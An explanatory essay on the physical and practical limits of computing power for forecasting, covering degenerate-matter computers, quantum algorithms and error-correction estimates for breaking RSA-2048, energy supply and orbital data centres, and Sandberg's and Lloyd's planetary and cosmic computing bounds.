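Even a stable lump of degenerate matter would need parts that store and process information. Sandberg calls a superfluid unsuitable for storage because it has no fixed positions to store bits in. Vortices and magnetic tubes running through it might keep their shape well enough, but he thinks they would hold little information for their volume. Nobody has demonstrated a switch or a wire that works at nuclear density.

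Some dense matter does have structure. Scientific American's *Neutron Stars Serve Up Plates of Nuclear Pasta* describes the "nuclear pasta" in a neutron star's crust, and Sandberg cites work suggesting that droplets, rods and sheets of quark matter might form deeper down. He adds that rich structure doesn't prove stable computing elements can exist. A computer needs structures that can be set, read and reset, and a pattern that forms by itself under pressure may not allow any of these. Each rod or sheet would also contain many neutrons, which would further reduce the number of bits per kilogram.

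Heat would be difficult to remove because the neutron cube has about one four-billionth of the surface area of the 10-centimetre cube. If both surfaces were perfectly black and at 300 kelvins, the neutron cube would radiate about 7 billionths of a watt and the larger cube 28 watts.

Running hot partly solves this, because radiated power rises with the fourth power of temperature. At 10^8 kelvins, the neutron cube would radiate 8 × 10^13 watts, enough to remove the heat from erasing about 9 × 10^28 bits per second. But the cube could perform up to 1.8 × 10^42 operations per second, so it could erase only one bit for every 20 trillion operations. It would also radiate away its thermal energy in a few microseconds unless something kept heating it. The ratio of erasures to operations is even lower for Chronos, which by Sandberg's figures could perform 10^85 operations per second but erase only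 7 × 10^53 bits, fewer than one for every 10^31 operations.

Robert Bradbury, who had designed a computer that would surround a star, asked on a mailing list in 2000 how to get energy into a computer made from a dense star and heat out of it. The science-fiction writer Charlie Stross (2000), in *Re: Computronium Limits*, suggested using the star's rotation and powerful magnetic field as a dynamo. That might supply energy, but it doesn't enlarge the surface through which heat escapes. Sandberg proposes dividing the mass among several neutron spheres in orbit around one another. They could lose heat faster, but signals would take longer to travel between them, which gives up part of the one advantage that density offers.

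### What would make it forecastable

Goertzel's broader reply is that present ignorance proves little. Engineering at the scale of atoms seemed just as far-fetched when Richard Feynman proposed it in 1959, and nanotechnology is now an established field. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because chemists in 1959 already knew of countless stable molecules, including some that living cells used as machines. Nobody knows of a comparable range of stable structures at nuclear density. The only long-lived examples on Earth are atomic nuclei, and electrical repulsion between protons limits even the heaviest to about 300 particles.

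Goertzel also suggests that an AI slightly better than humans at physics might work out how to stabilise degenerate matter at Earth's gravity. Such an AI might well settle the calculations sooner, but it could find that no stable structure exists. He doesn't make AI progress depend on the idea, and strongly suspects that machines can become far more intelligent than people without femtotech.

Physicists are still working out how dense matter behaves. Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Journey to the Center of a Neutron Star* (2025) describes how an MIT team used the Frontier supercomputer to predict the relation between pressure and density inside neutron stars. According to the article, nobody can create this matter in a laboratory and test it. Knowing that relation better would help astronomers work out how heavy a neutron star can be, but engineers still wouldn't know how to store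 a bit in one.

A forecast needs something that people can measure and improve. Moore extrapolated from five data points, and computing with degenerate matter has none. The first useful evidence would be a lump of matter at nuclear density, much larger than an atomic nucleus, that lasts without a star's gravity. Experimenters would then have to put it into either of two long-lived states and read out which. Next, they would have to build a switch that works repeatedly and measure its speed, error rate and heat output. Only a series of improving switches would provide a trend to extrapolate, and forecasters would still need to know what each one cost.

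## What quantum computers add to the limit

Quantum computers already exist, unlike computers made of degenerate matter, so researchers can measure how fast they improve. People sometimes propose them as successors to ordinary ("classical") computers once transistors stop shrinking. The Simons Foundation's *A Quantum Continuation for Moore's Law?* rejects this idea because quantum computers beat classical ones only at specific tasks, such as factoring numbers and simulating molecules.

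### Qubits and interference

A qubit is a quantum system with two distinguishable states, 0 and 1, that can also be in a superposition of both. Two numbers called amplitudes describe the superposition, one for each state. The square of an amplitude's size is the probability of reading that state. Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative, so they can cancel.

For example, one common gate turns 0 into a superposition with amplitudes of 0.71 for 0 and 0.71 for 1, and turns 1 into one with amplitudes of 0.71 for 0 and −0.71 for 1. If a qubit starts at 0 and goes through this gate once, reading it gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, but if it goes through twice, reading it always gives 0. This is because the two routes to 1 have amplitudes of 0.5 and −0.5, which cancel, while the two routes to 0 each have an amplitude of 0.5, which add up to 1. This is called interference.

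A set of n qubits has 2^n amplitudes, one for every string of n bits. A quantum computer can test a superposition of all these strings in one operation, which people describe as trying every answer at once, but reading the qubits gives only one string. If the computer put 2^80 candidates into an equal superposition, tested them and read the result, it would get one random candidate and learn whether that candidate had passed, which is no better than testing a random guess. An algorithm helps only if it makes the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel, and researchers know how to do this for only some problems.

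Holevo's theorem (1973) limits the information that can be read from n qubits to n classical bits. Describing 300 qubits takes more amplitudes than there are atoms in the observable universe, yet reading them yields at most 300 bits. In *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*, Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026) find a large saving in memory for certain tasks, though they note that this limit makes such a saving look unlikely at first.

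### The physical limits still apply

Quantum computers don't escape the physical limits on speed and memory. The Margolus–Levitin bound on speed comes from quantum mechanics, and Holevo's theorem rules out using superposition to store extra data. As in other reversible computers, the gates don't erase information, but resetting the qubits that detect errors does.

Quantum computers need fewer steps than classical computers for some problems, so they can solve larger versions of those problems within the same limit on operations. With 10^50 tests, a classical computer can search at most 10^50 candidates, while a quantum computer that performed the same number of tests one after another could search about 10^100.

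### Shor's factoring algorithm

RSA encryption is secure only if nobody can factor a large number N that is the product of two secret primes. In RSA-2048, N has 2,048 bits. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a fast quantum algorithm for factoring, which works by finding how often a sequence repeats.

If N is 15, dividing the successive powers of 7 by N leaves remainders of 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then the same four again, so the period is 4. Raising 7 to half the period gives 49. Of the numbers on either side, 48 shares the factor 3 with 15, and 50 shares the factor 5. For some starting numbers this fails, and the computer tries another. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean*, a 2026 project, wrote out the reduction from factoring to period finding in a language for machine-checked proofs.

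For a 2,048-bit number, the period is far too long to find by listing remainders. A quantum computer puts a huge range of exponents into superposition and calculates all their remainders together. It then applies a quantum Fourier transform. Because the remainders repeat regularly, the transform makes the amplitudes cancel except near values that reveal the period.

Gidney and Ekerå (2019) estimated in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* that factoring an n-bit number takes about 0.3n³ Toffoli gates, which reversible computers can also use. Doubling n therefore takes about eight times as many gates. The number of steps in the best known classical methods grows faster than any fixed power of n.

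### Grover's search and the square-root limit

Grover's algorithm searches for a candidate that passes a test when testing is the only way to tell the candidates apart. Suppose one of four candidates passes and each starts with an amplitude of 0.5. The test flips the sign of the passing candidate's amplitude, to −0.5, which brings the average of the four amplitudes to 0.25. The computer then reflects each amplitude a about this average, replacing it with 2 × 0.25 − a. The three wrong amplitudes become 0 and the right one becomes 1, so the computer finds the answer with certainty after one test, while a classical computer could need three.

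With N candidates, each early round adds about 2/√N to the correct candidate's amplitude, so the number of rounds needed grows with √N instead of N. *Quantum Error Detection For Early Term Fault-Tolerant Quantum Algorithms* (2025) gives the best number of rounds as about (π/4) × 2^(k/2) for k-bit candidates. Further rounds reduce the correct candidate's amplitude.

Charles Bennett and three colleagues proved in 1997 that no quantum algorithm can do fundamentally better. They considered running any search of T tests on a problem in which no candidate passes. In each test, the candidates' squared amplitudes add up to at most 1, so over the whole search they add up to at most T. At least one of the N candidates, x, therefore has a total of at most T/N.

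Now change the problem so that x passes. In each test, this changes the computer's state by at most twice the amplitude of x. Since the squares of those T amplitudes add up to at most T/N, the amplitudes themselves add up to at most √(T × T/N), and so

total change ≤ 2T/√N.

If T is much smaller than √N, the computer ends in almost the same state whether or not x passes, so no measurement can reliably tell the two cases apart.

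The proof assumes that the algorithm can learn about candidates only by testing them. Shor's algorithm can achieve far more than a square-root speedup because it exploits a regular structure in factoring.

### What nobody has proved about BQP and NP

BQP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a quantum computer can solve efficiently with at most a one-in-three chance of error. Repeating the computation can make that chance as small as needed. "Efficiently" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of problems for which a classical computer can efficiently check the evidence for a "yes". NP includes many scheduling and routing problems, as well as a yes-or-no version of factoring.

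Nobody has proved whether BQP contains all of NP. The square-root limit means that a quantum computer can't solve every NP problem efficiently just by testing candidates, but an algorithm might exploit the structure of the problems. Most computer scientists doubt that such an algorithm exists. Nobody has proved that every problem in BQP is in NP, either.

Nobody has proved that quantum computers can efficiently solve any problem that classical computers can't solve efficiently. BPP, the class of problems that classical computers can solve efficiently, could still equal BQP, the quantum equivalent. The case that Shor's algorithm beats classical computers therefore rests on decades of failure to find a fast classical factoring method. Grover's algorithm has a proven advantage, but only for problems where testing candidate answers is the only way to learn anything about the solution.

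### A search of 2^80 candidates

Suppose one of 2^80 possible keys is correct. On average, a classical computer has to try half of them, or about 6 × 10^23. At 10^15 tests a second, this takes about 19 years.

Grover's method needs about 8.6 × 10^11 tests. If each test takes 1,000 logical gates and the machine performs 10^6 gates a second, a test takes a millisecond and the search takes about 27 years. The quantum computer runs 700 billion times fewer tests than the classical computer but finishes later, because each test takes a trillion times as long.

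The result is easy to reverse. Each row of the table changes one assumption.

| Change | Classical (years) | Quantum (years) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 27 |
| 10^7 quantum gates a second | 19 | 2.7 |
| 40,000 quantum gates a second | 19 | 680 |
| 150,000 gates per quantum test | 19 | 4,100 |
| 10^12 classical tests a second | 19,000 | 27 |
| 2^90 candidates | 20,000 | 880 |
| 100 machines of each kind | 0.19 | 2.7 |

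The less favourable quantum figures come from published designs. *Quantum Resource Analysis of Low-Round Keccak/SHA-3 Preimage Attack* (2025) applies Grover's method to a weakened version of a standard hash function, which turns data into a short code. Its totals imply roughly 150,000 gates per test. A leading design for breaking RSA-2048 would run 40,000 gates a second.

The classical rate depends on the budget. If a classical test also takes 1,000 operations, running 10^15 tests a second requires about a thousand H100s. A single H100 would need 19,000 years to run the same tests.

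Adding machines speeds up a classical search more than a quantum one. A hundred classical computers can divide the candidates and finish 100 times faster than one. A hundred quantum computers that divide the candidates finish only 10 times faster, because each still has to run a tenth as many tests as a single machine searching alone.

The quantum computer always wins if the search is large enough, but the search may then take too long to be useful. If the classical machine performs R tests a second and each quantum test takes τ seconds, the two finish together when the search takes

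(π²/8) × R × τ² seconds.

Under the original assumptions this is 39 years, but at 150,000 gates per test it is about 880,000 years. Reducing it to one year would require a quantum test to take at most 0.16 milliseconds.

Published assessments agree that Grover's method is unlikely to be practical soon. The textbook *Understanding Quantum Information and Computation* (2025) expects faster classical clock speeds to cancel its advantage for any search feasible in the near future, though it doesn't rule out a benefit later. *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (2026) reviews three earlier analyses and concludes that square-root savings rarely exceed the overhead of error correction.

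Experiments are still tiny. *Improvement of performance of Grover's algorithm* (2026) reports searches on three to five qubits of IBM machines, or 8 to 32 candidates. In *Demonstration of measurement-free universal fault-tolerant quantum computation* (2025), a small search succeeded 76% of the time on unprotected qubits. A simulation of the error-protected version succeeded only 40% of the time, compared with 46% for the best classical strategy.

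### The cost of correcting errors

The 27-year search would use nearly 10^15 gates, so it would need fewer than about one in 10^15 to fail. Designers of quantum computers commonly assume that a physical gate fails about once in a thousand operations. They therefore spread the information in each logical qubit over many physical qubits. The computer repeatedly compares groups of physical qubits without reading the data, and a program called a decoder works out which errors occurred.

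Adding qubits helps only if the physical error rate, p, is below a threshold, p_th. Otherwise the extra qubits introduce more errors than the code can correct. Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, give the usual approximation for the logical error rate:

p_L ∝ (p/p_th)^((d+1)/2).

Here d is the code distance, which measures how many simultaneous errors it takes to corrupt the logical qubit. If p is a tenth of the threshold, raising d by 2 cuts the logical error rate tenfold. The number of physical qubits grows only with the square of d, as *Resource Estimation via Efficient Compilation of Key Quantum Primitives* (2026) explains. Raising d from 7 to 25 would cut the logical error rate a billionfold with about 13 times as many physical qubits.

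*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (Gidney, 2025) describes a machine that still needs 900,000 physical qubits. It is designed to have about one error per 10^15 rounds of checks on each logical qubit. Each active logical qubit needs 1,352 physical qubits, and each idle one needs 430. About 170,000 of the machine's physical qubits are in the region that makes and uses "magic states", the specially prepared states that Toffoli gates use up.

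Even so, the machine would complete only one Toffoli gate every 25 microseconds, or 40,000 a second. An H100 performs about 25 billion times as many arithmetic operations a second.

### What the machines of 2026 can do

In *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers*, Proctor, Hart and colleagues (2026) ran random circuits on several leading machines and recorded the largest circuit that each could run with acceptable accuracy (roughly 61% on their measure). They also converted the requirements for breaking RSA-2048 into the same units.

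| Machine | Operations in largest circuit | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Google Willow | 216 | 20,000,000 |
| IBM Boston | 204 | 310,000 |
| Quantinuum Helios | 1,504 | 303 |
| Helios with logical qubits | 40 | 4.9 |
| Needed for RSA-2048 in five days | 250,000,000 | 5,700 |

Willow and the IBM machine, which use superconducting qubits, are already fast enough. Helios uses charged atoms, which are slower but more accurate. Every machine's largest circuit is still roughly 100,000 to a million times too small.

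Circuit sizes have doubled about every 1.4 years on Quantinuum's machines and every 2.1 years on IBM's. If this continued, circuits would become large enough to be useful between 2050 and 2070. But Proctor and colleagues don't expect unprotected qubits to ever reach those sizes, because physical error rates limit circuit size. Progress with logical qubits could be much faster. Under some hardware plans, scientifically useful machines would arrive in the early 2030s, which would require the trend to speed up about fourfold.

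The logical qubits in the benchmark performed worse than unprotected qubits on the same machine, partly because the researchers chose a simple code. In October 2026, Lavasani and colleagues reported much better results from Helios with a different code. As they increased the number of physical qubits storing one logical qubit from 13 to 37 and then 73, the error rate per round of checks fell from 5.5 × 10^-4 to 3.8 × 10^-5 and then 5 × 10^-6. Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'* gives 7.7 × 10^-4 for Willow in comparable tests.

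The lowest error rate comes from three failures in 29,000 runs, so the true rate could easily be nearly twice as high. If each further step also reduced errors twelvefold, reaching an error rate of 10^-15 would take nine more steps and about 940 physical qubits per logical qubit. Nobody has tested whether the trend would continue that far.

Lavasani and colleagues also ran logical gates with about a thirteenth of the error rate of unprotected gates. These were all Clifford gates, a limited set that a classical computer can simulate efficiently. The team has yet to show similar gains in preparing the magic states needed for other gates, and it decoded the errors after the runs instead of during them.

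Quantinuum (2026) says the accuracy is now in the target range for a fully error-corrected machine it plans to make available by 2029. In the same press release, Robin Blume-Kohout of Sandia National Laboratories said a larger version could become useful with fewer than a million physical qubits. He didn't work on the experiment, but he and several of its authors had written the September benchmark together.

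The number of logical qubits is, by itself, a poor measure of what a quantum computer can do. In *Computing with many encoded logical qubits beyond break-even*, Dasu, DeCross and colleagues (2026) used 48 to 94 logical qubits and got better results than with unprotected ones. But they discarded runs in which the machine detected errors. One of the codes they build on adds only two physical qubits to any number of logical ones, and can detect a single error but not correct it. Discarding runs works for short circuits, but in a circuit with billions of gates almost every run would contain an error.

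*Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (2026) reports that the error rate per round for two logical qubits fell from 2.1 × 10^-4 to about 5 × 10^-5 when the number of physical qubits protecting them rose from 10 to 20. A count of logical qubits is therefore more useful when reported with the error rate, the gate speed and the share of runs discarded.

### Estimates for breaking RSA-2048

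The estimated size of a machine that could break RSA-2048 has fallen quickly.

| Estimate | Physical qubits | Time | Hardware assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | Flat grid, 0.1% gate errors |
| Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week | The same |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture*, 2026 | Under 100,000 | A month | 0.1% errors, many more connections per qubit |
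| Pappalardo, 2026 | About 23,000 | 3.14 days | "Cat qubits" that never suffer bit flips |

The assumptions about hardware stayed the same between 2019 and 2025, so the twentyfold reduction came from better algorithms and error correction. Gidney saw no way to cut the figure by another factor of ten without changing those assumptions.

*The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) uses error-correcting codes that need connections between distant qubits. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) objects that a chip with these connections could be harder to build than a larger but simpler one, and that researchers haven't yet tested the codes in extensive simulations. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, 2026) raises the requirement to about 45,000 qubits under a less favourable assumption.

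Hardware that uses charged atoms is slower and might take a millisecond for each round of checks instead of a microsecond. With a million atoms and one error per 10,000 operations, *The Pinnacle Architecture* estimates that the computation would take just under three months. Finishing in a week would require 12 million atoms.

Algorithms are still improving too. Gidney's main design uses 6.5 billion Toffoli gates for each number factored. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) used a language model to help find circuits that need fewer than a billion. *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (2026) also reduces the gate count and cites a paper claiming that Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 atomic qubits.

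These estimates may still be too low for real hardware. *Standard estimators cannot represent fault-tolerant workloads at measured error rates* (2026) replaced the usual error rate of 0.1% with rates measured in superconducting machines. The median requirement rose to 4.6 times the usual figure, and the 90% interval spanned a factor of about forty. The interval is so wide because the number of qubits needed rises steeply as the physical error rate approaches the threshold.

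### Speed-up factors that didn't last

Laboratories have also claimed quantum advantage, meaning that their machines did something no classical computer could do in a reasonable time. These claims usually involve sampling, in which a quantum computer produces random strings with the probabilities that a particular circuit defines.

In 2019, a 53-qubit processor took 200 seconds to produce samples that its makers thought would take a classical computer 10,000 years, a speed-up of about 1.6 billion times. Other researchers soon estimated that a supercomputer could do it in two and a half days, which reduced the speed-up to about 1,000 times. *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* (Qiu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) recounts how classical methods eventually produced better samples in less time than the experiment. The 10,000-year estimate was for one classical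 algorithm, so it did not rule out faster ones.

A similar reversal took only months in 2026. In July, IBM and the University of Chicago announced a sampling experiment with built-in error checks. *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment* (2026) analysed the original 70-qubit circuit, and the experimenters revised the design to 64 qubits in a ring. Qiu and colleagues then matched the revised experiment with eight graphics chips. Their simulation took 864 seconds, compared with 870 on the quantum machine, and produced more accurate samples. They also beat an earlier 70-qubit experiment in the same series, which some estimates had said would take a classical computer as long as 10^25 seconds.

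The error checks made the revised circuit easier to simulate. T gates make such a circuit hard for classical computers, but the designers could put them only where they wouldn't disturb the checks. Only one of the 314 T gates was in the first 50 of the circuit's 73 layers, and T gates near the end add little to the work of simulating it classically. Qiu and colleagues don't claim that every checkable experiment must have this weakness.

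A forecaster who had taken any of the earlier speedup factors as a measure of computing power would have been wrong by many orders of magnitude. Newer claims may hold up better, such as the 61-qubit experiment reported in *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers* (2026), but producing random-circuit samples has little practical use.

### Machine learning

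Zhao and colleagues list several reasons researchers doubt that quantum computers will speed up machine learning. Many proposed speed-ups apply only to contrived problems. Others disappeared when someone found a classical algorithm that did nearly as well. Some types of quantum model are also hard to train.

Loading data is another obstacle. Many quantum algorithms need to access an entire dataset in superposition, which would require a special quantum memory. The classical hardware needed to run that memory could often solve the problem directly.

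Zhao and colleagues avoid this memory by processing examples one at a time and discarding each after use. They prove that a small quantum computer can do certain kinds of classification and data compression for which a classical computer would need exponentially more memory. The proof would hold even if BPP equalled BQP. The result is consistent with Holevo's theorem because the user needs only a short answer, such as whether a film review is positive, and never recovers the full dataset.

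This is the strongest theoretical result so far, but the saving is in memory. The quantum computer still has to process a number of examples that grows at least roughly in proportion to the size of the problem. For data that stays the same, the theorems don't establish whether it would finish sooner than a classical computer with enough memory.

The tests on film reviews and gene activity were also classical simulations. They suggested that fewer than 60 logical qubits could replace classical memories up to a million times larger. Such a memory would hold at most about 60 million numbers, or 240 megabytes at four bytes each, which fits on a phone. In practice, the saving would matter only for datasets too large for classical memory, and only if the quantum computer could take in the examples fast enough.

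None of this shows that quantum computers could beat classical chips at the matrix multiplications needed to train today's large AI models.

### Estimating task by task

Forecasts of general computing power usually count operations per second or per dollar. A quantum computer performs far fewer operations by either measure, so it has an advantage only on particular tasks. For Grover's search, the advantage also depends on the number of candidates. The quantum computer is 1.4 times slower in the 2^80 example but 22 times faster with 2^90 candidates.

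Even a huge speed-up on one task may barely affect the total. If a share f of all computing becomes s times faster, the whole workload becomes faster by a factor of

1/(1 − f + f/s).

If 2% of computing becomes infinitely fast, computing as a whole speeds up by only about 2%. So a forecaster would be making a serious mistake by adding nine orders of magnitude to a hardware forecast because quantum computers are a billion times faster at some task.

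The best objection to this formula is that it counts only the computing people do today. Quantum computers could make new calculations possible, and some might be very valuable. One candidate is finding the energy levels of FeMoco, a cluster of metal and sulphur atoms that helps bacteria take nitrogen from the air. Proctor and colleagues cite an estimate that this would require 1,459 logical qubits and 10^9 Toffoli gates. A forecaster should list such calculations separately, with a date and a cost for each.

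For each task, a forecaster would compare the best classical method with the quantum one at the problem size people need. The quantum estimate should include loading the data, correcting errors and repeating failed runs, and both estimates should use the same budget. The forecaster would then estimate when a suitable machine might exist and how much people would use it.

For RSA-2048, the main uncertainty is when someone will build a machine with well over a thousand accurate logical qubits. The speed-up could be enormous, but demand for breaking RSA would shrink as people switched to other encryption. For unstructured search, the time per test matters most, and published figures suggest that a quantum computer would have to run for decades or longer before it offered any benefit. For training large AI models, the multiplier should stay at 1 until someone demonstrates a saving in total time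 or cost on real hardware.

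## How much energy and matter could be used

Total computing power is operations per joule multiplied by the power supply in watts, so a ceiling on operations per joule does not limit it alone. A civilization whose chips were as efficient as possible could still do a thousand times more computing by using a thousand times more energy. Its energy supply would depend on how far it expanded, and could range from part of one planet's sunlight to the whole output of a star and eventually energy from other galaxies.

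### From data centres to the Sun

The International Energy Agency expects data centres to use nearly 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by the end of the decade, roughly double what they use now, according to TelecomTV's *Orbital unveils plan to trial space datacentres*. Present use therefore averages about 57 billion watts. In 2025 Forethought estimated AI's share at 10 to 20%, which would be roughly 10 billion watts, though the share has probably grown since.

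Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10^26 watts in all directions, about 2.2 billion times as much. The table shows how much computing each supply would allow at Forethought's efficiency figure for current chips and at its efficiency ceiling for computers that erase information at room temperature.

| Energy supply | Watts | FLOP/s at 10^13 per joule | FLOP/s at 3 × 10^19 per joule |
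|---|---|---|---|
| AI data centres | 10^10 | 10^23 | 3 × 10^29 |
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7 × 10^17 | 1.7 × 10^30 | 5 × 10^36 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10^26 | 3.8 × 10^39 | 10^46 |

A Sun-powered computer at the erasure ceiling would do 23 orders of magnitude more computation than today's AI data centres. Nearly 17 of those orders come from the energy supply.

Forethought's own estimate of this growth, which it calls chip production, is lower. It assumes that AI's share of the world's electricity could rise a hundredfold, from 0.1–0.3% to 10–30%, and that solar power on Earth could capture about 3,000 times as much energy as the present economy does. Together these give a factor of 300,000, which Forethought rounds down to 5 orders of magnitude. Solar power in space could capture a billion times more energy than solar power on Earth, adding 9 orders of magnitude.

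An increase of fourteen orders of magnitude from 10 billion watts gives 10^24 watts, about 1/400 of the Sun's output. The gap is partly due to rounding and partly due to AI receiving only a limited share of the energy. The estimate counts only the energy available to run chips, so it assumes that mines and factories can supply enough chips to use it.

Even with fusion reactors, waste heat would keep computers on Earth from using much more power than the planet gets from sunlight. Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts from the Sun and radiates the same amount. Radiated power rises with the fourth power of temperature, so adding 1% from another source would raise the planet's absolute temperature by about 0.25%, or 0.7 °C, before any climate feedbacks. Solar panels mostly avoid this problem, since the sunlight they collect would have warmed the ground anyway.

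### Data centres in orbit

Several companies want to take the first step beyond Earth's share of sunlight by putting data centres in orbit, where panels can stay in the sun almost all the time. So far they have launched very little. The start-up Starcloud sent up a refrigerator-sized satellite with one Nvidia graphics chip in November 2025, as Urbain (2025), in *Eyes turn to space to feed power-hungry data centers*, reported. The chip was an H100, and Starcloud used it to train a small AI model in orbit, according to Scripps News' *Could AI data centers run in space?*

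Google launched a test satellite in October 2026 carrying four of its AI chips, which together have about the computing power of one server. Before the launch, engineers used a particle accelerator in California to expose the chips to a radiation dose equal to five years in space. The radiation flipped some bits, but restarting the chips usually fixed this.

Cooling may be the harder problem. A satellite has to radiate all its heat because a vacuum has no air or water to carry it away, though advocates told Urbain that data centres are easier to cool in space. Google's project leader said the chips could run for only about 15 minutes before shutting down to cool, according to Scripps News.

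The plans are far larger. The Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026) reports that the US Federal Communications Commission authorised SpaceX's Starmind constellation on 25 November. Amazon's satellite business, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society had opposed it. Objections included the risk that satellites would collide or fail to leave orbit safely. Approval isn't evidence that the system will work. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) reports that the licence will lapse if SpaceX doesn't launch the first satellite by 25 November 2033.

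According to Szondy, each satellite has a peak power of 250 kilowatts and a 110-square-metre radiator. If both faces of the radiator were perfectly black, they would have to be at about 100 °C to radiate that much heat. At 60 °C they would radiate only about 150 kilowatts, so either the radiators will run very hot or the satellites won't sustain their peak power for long.

A million satellites at peak power would use 250 billion watts, more than twice what the International Energy Agency expects all data centres to use at the end of the decade. The satellites' power use would be 25 times the 10 billion watts in the table, an increase of only 1.4 of Forethought's 14 orders of magnitude.

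The hardware for such satellites is also still a plan. On 1 December 2026, Nvidia announced a computer for orbital data centres, designed with SpaceX, which packs 72 graphics chips into about 500 kilograms. Nvidia intends to start launching them in 2027, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia and SpaceX Unveil Kyber Galaxy, a Half-Ton AI Supercomputer* (2026). A million of these computers, one per satellite, would weigh about half a million tonnes, not counting panels and radiators. A smaller company, Orbital, plans to launch its first test satellite in April 2027.

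Engineers' doubts about orbital data centres are mostly about cost rather than physics. Christopher Limbach of the University of Michigan told Urbain that the real question was whether the idea made economic sense. Google's project leader expects launch prices to fall enough by the mid-2030s that running a data centre in space will cost about as much as running one on the ground. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has said AI in space could become cheaper within three years, which critics quoted by TelecomTV called optimistic. Nobody has yet published the cost per FLOP of a continuously running orbital data centre.

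### Planet-sized and star-sized computers

A very large computer has trouble getting rid of heat because its volume grows faster than its surface. Sandberg works out the largest radius for a solid ball that gives off P watts per cubic metre and radiates from its surface at temperature T:

r = 3σT⁴/P,

where σ is the constant in the law of thermal radiation, 5.67 × 10^-8 watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. At 1,000 kelvins, about as hot as molecular machinery could stand, a ball that gave off one watt per cubic metre could have a radius of 170 kilometres. A human body gives off about 1,400 watts per cubic metre, and a ball that produced heat at that rate could have a radius of only 120 metres. Sandberg notes that a sphere is the worst shape for cooling, and that a machine could pump its heat out to large radiators.

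His design for a planet-sized computer, Zeus, avoids most of the heat by using reversible logic. It is a diamond sphere with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. At 4 kelvins, it would radiate 10 billion watts into space, about as much power as AI data centres use today. That would allow it to erase 2.6 × 10^32 bits per second.

Running Zeus hotter would let it erase more bits per second but fewer per joule. At 300 kelvins it could radiate 4.7 × 10^17 watts, nearly three times the sunlight that Earth intercepts, and erase 1.6 × 10^38 bits per second. That is about 600,000 times as many erasures as when it runs cold, for 46 million times as much energy. Running it hot would therefore suit a civilization that is short of time rather than energy.

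Wiring would take up almost all the space inside Zeus. Sandberg divides the computer into nodes 0.3 millimetres wide and links each one to about 100 others, with 1% of the links running long distances. Those few long links would need about 2,200 times the volume of the nodes. He therefore puts the nodes in a layer 1,350 metres thick at the surface and fills the interior with connections. The layer has room for about 5 × 10^28 nodes. (Sandberg prints a number a billion times higher, which wouldn't fit inside the sphere.)

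Raw materials and gravity also limit the size. Zeus needs more carbon than the Earth's entire mass, and Sandberg suggests taking it from the cores of giant planets or from the Sun. A diamond sphere with a radius above about 9,760 kilometres would crush the bonds at its centre. Halving the density would double the maximum radius and quadruple the maximum mass, but signals would take twice as long to cross the sphere.

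Using all the Sun's energy requires a different design, because a single planet couldn't radiate that much heat. Sandberg's Uranos is a swarm of solar collectors and computers at Earth's distance from the Sun, where their temperature would settle at 395 kelvins. If the swarm turned 30% of the sunlight into useful power, it would have 1.2 × 10^26 watts and could erase about 3 × 10^46 bits per second. Sandberg's figures are a quarter as large because he uses 3 × 10^25 watts, which is less than 8% of the Sun's output. If each FLOP requires ten erasures, the corrected total is 3 × 10^45 FLOP/s, about a third of the figure in the table.

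The 10^46 figure assumes a temperature of 300 kelvins. A shell of computers would need a radius 1.7 times Earth's distance from the Sun, a little beyond Mars's orbit, to radiate the Sun's whole output at that temperature. Sandberg estimates that the planets and smaller bodies contain 1.7 × 10^26 kilograms of matter other than hydrogen and helium, enough for about 200 kilograms per square metre of such a shell. The total amount of matter would therefore not be the main constraint at this size, though the supply of particular elements might be.

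A larger shell would be colder and could erase more bits with the same sunlight. Sandberg's formula gives a best radius of 6.8 × 10^14 metres, about 4,500 times Earth's distance from the Sun, where the shell would be at 6 kelvins. He says it could erase 1.2 × 10^50 bits per second, but his formula gives about 3.5 × 10^48. The lower figure is still 26 times the rate at room temperature. Sandberg rejects the design as impractical because all the available matter, spread over such a shell, would form a film about 30 nanometres thick at the density of water, and signals would take weeks to cross the shell.

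Signal delay also limits very large machines. A signal takes 0.03 seconds to travel from the centre of Zeus to its surface, and an average of 660 seconds between distant parts of Uranos. With parts that switch in a picosecond, Uranos could perform nearly 10^15 steps in sequence in that time. Sandberg calculates that a mind could span at most 30,000 kilometres if the whole of it had to react as quickly as a human. He suggests that larger minds might work like human brains, with small regions handling fast reactions and slower processes coordinating them. A swarm the size of Uranos would suit work such as running billions of separate programs.

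### Totals for the universe

In 2002 Lloyd estimated how much computing all the matter in the observable universe could have done since the Big Bang. The energy bound on speed allows about E/ħ operations per second, ignoring small factors. The matter inside a region whose radius is the distance light travels in time t, the age of the universe, has an energy of about ρc² × c³t³, where ρ is its density. Multiplying by the age gives

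operations ≈ ρc⁵t⁴/ħ ≈ 10^120.

Lloyd estimates that all this matter could store about 10^90 bits, treating it as hot radiation, as he did with the one-kilogram computer. Including gravity could raise that to 10^120 bits, but physicists would need a quantum theory of gravity to be sure.

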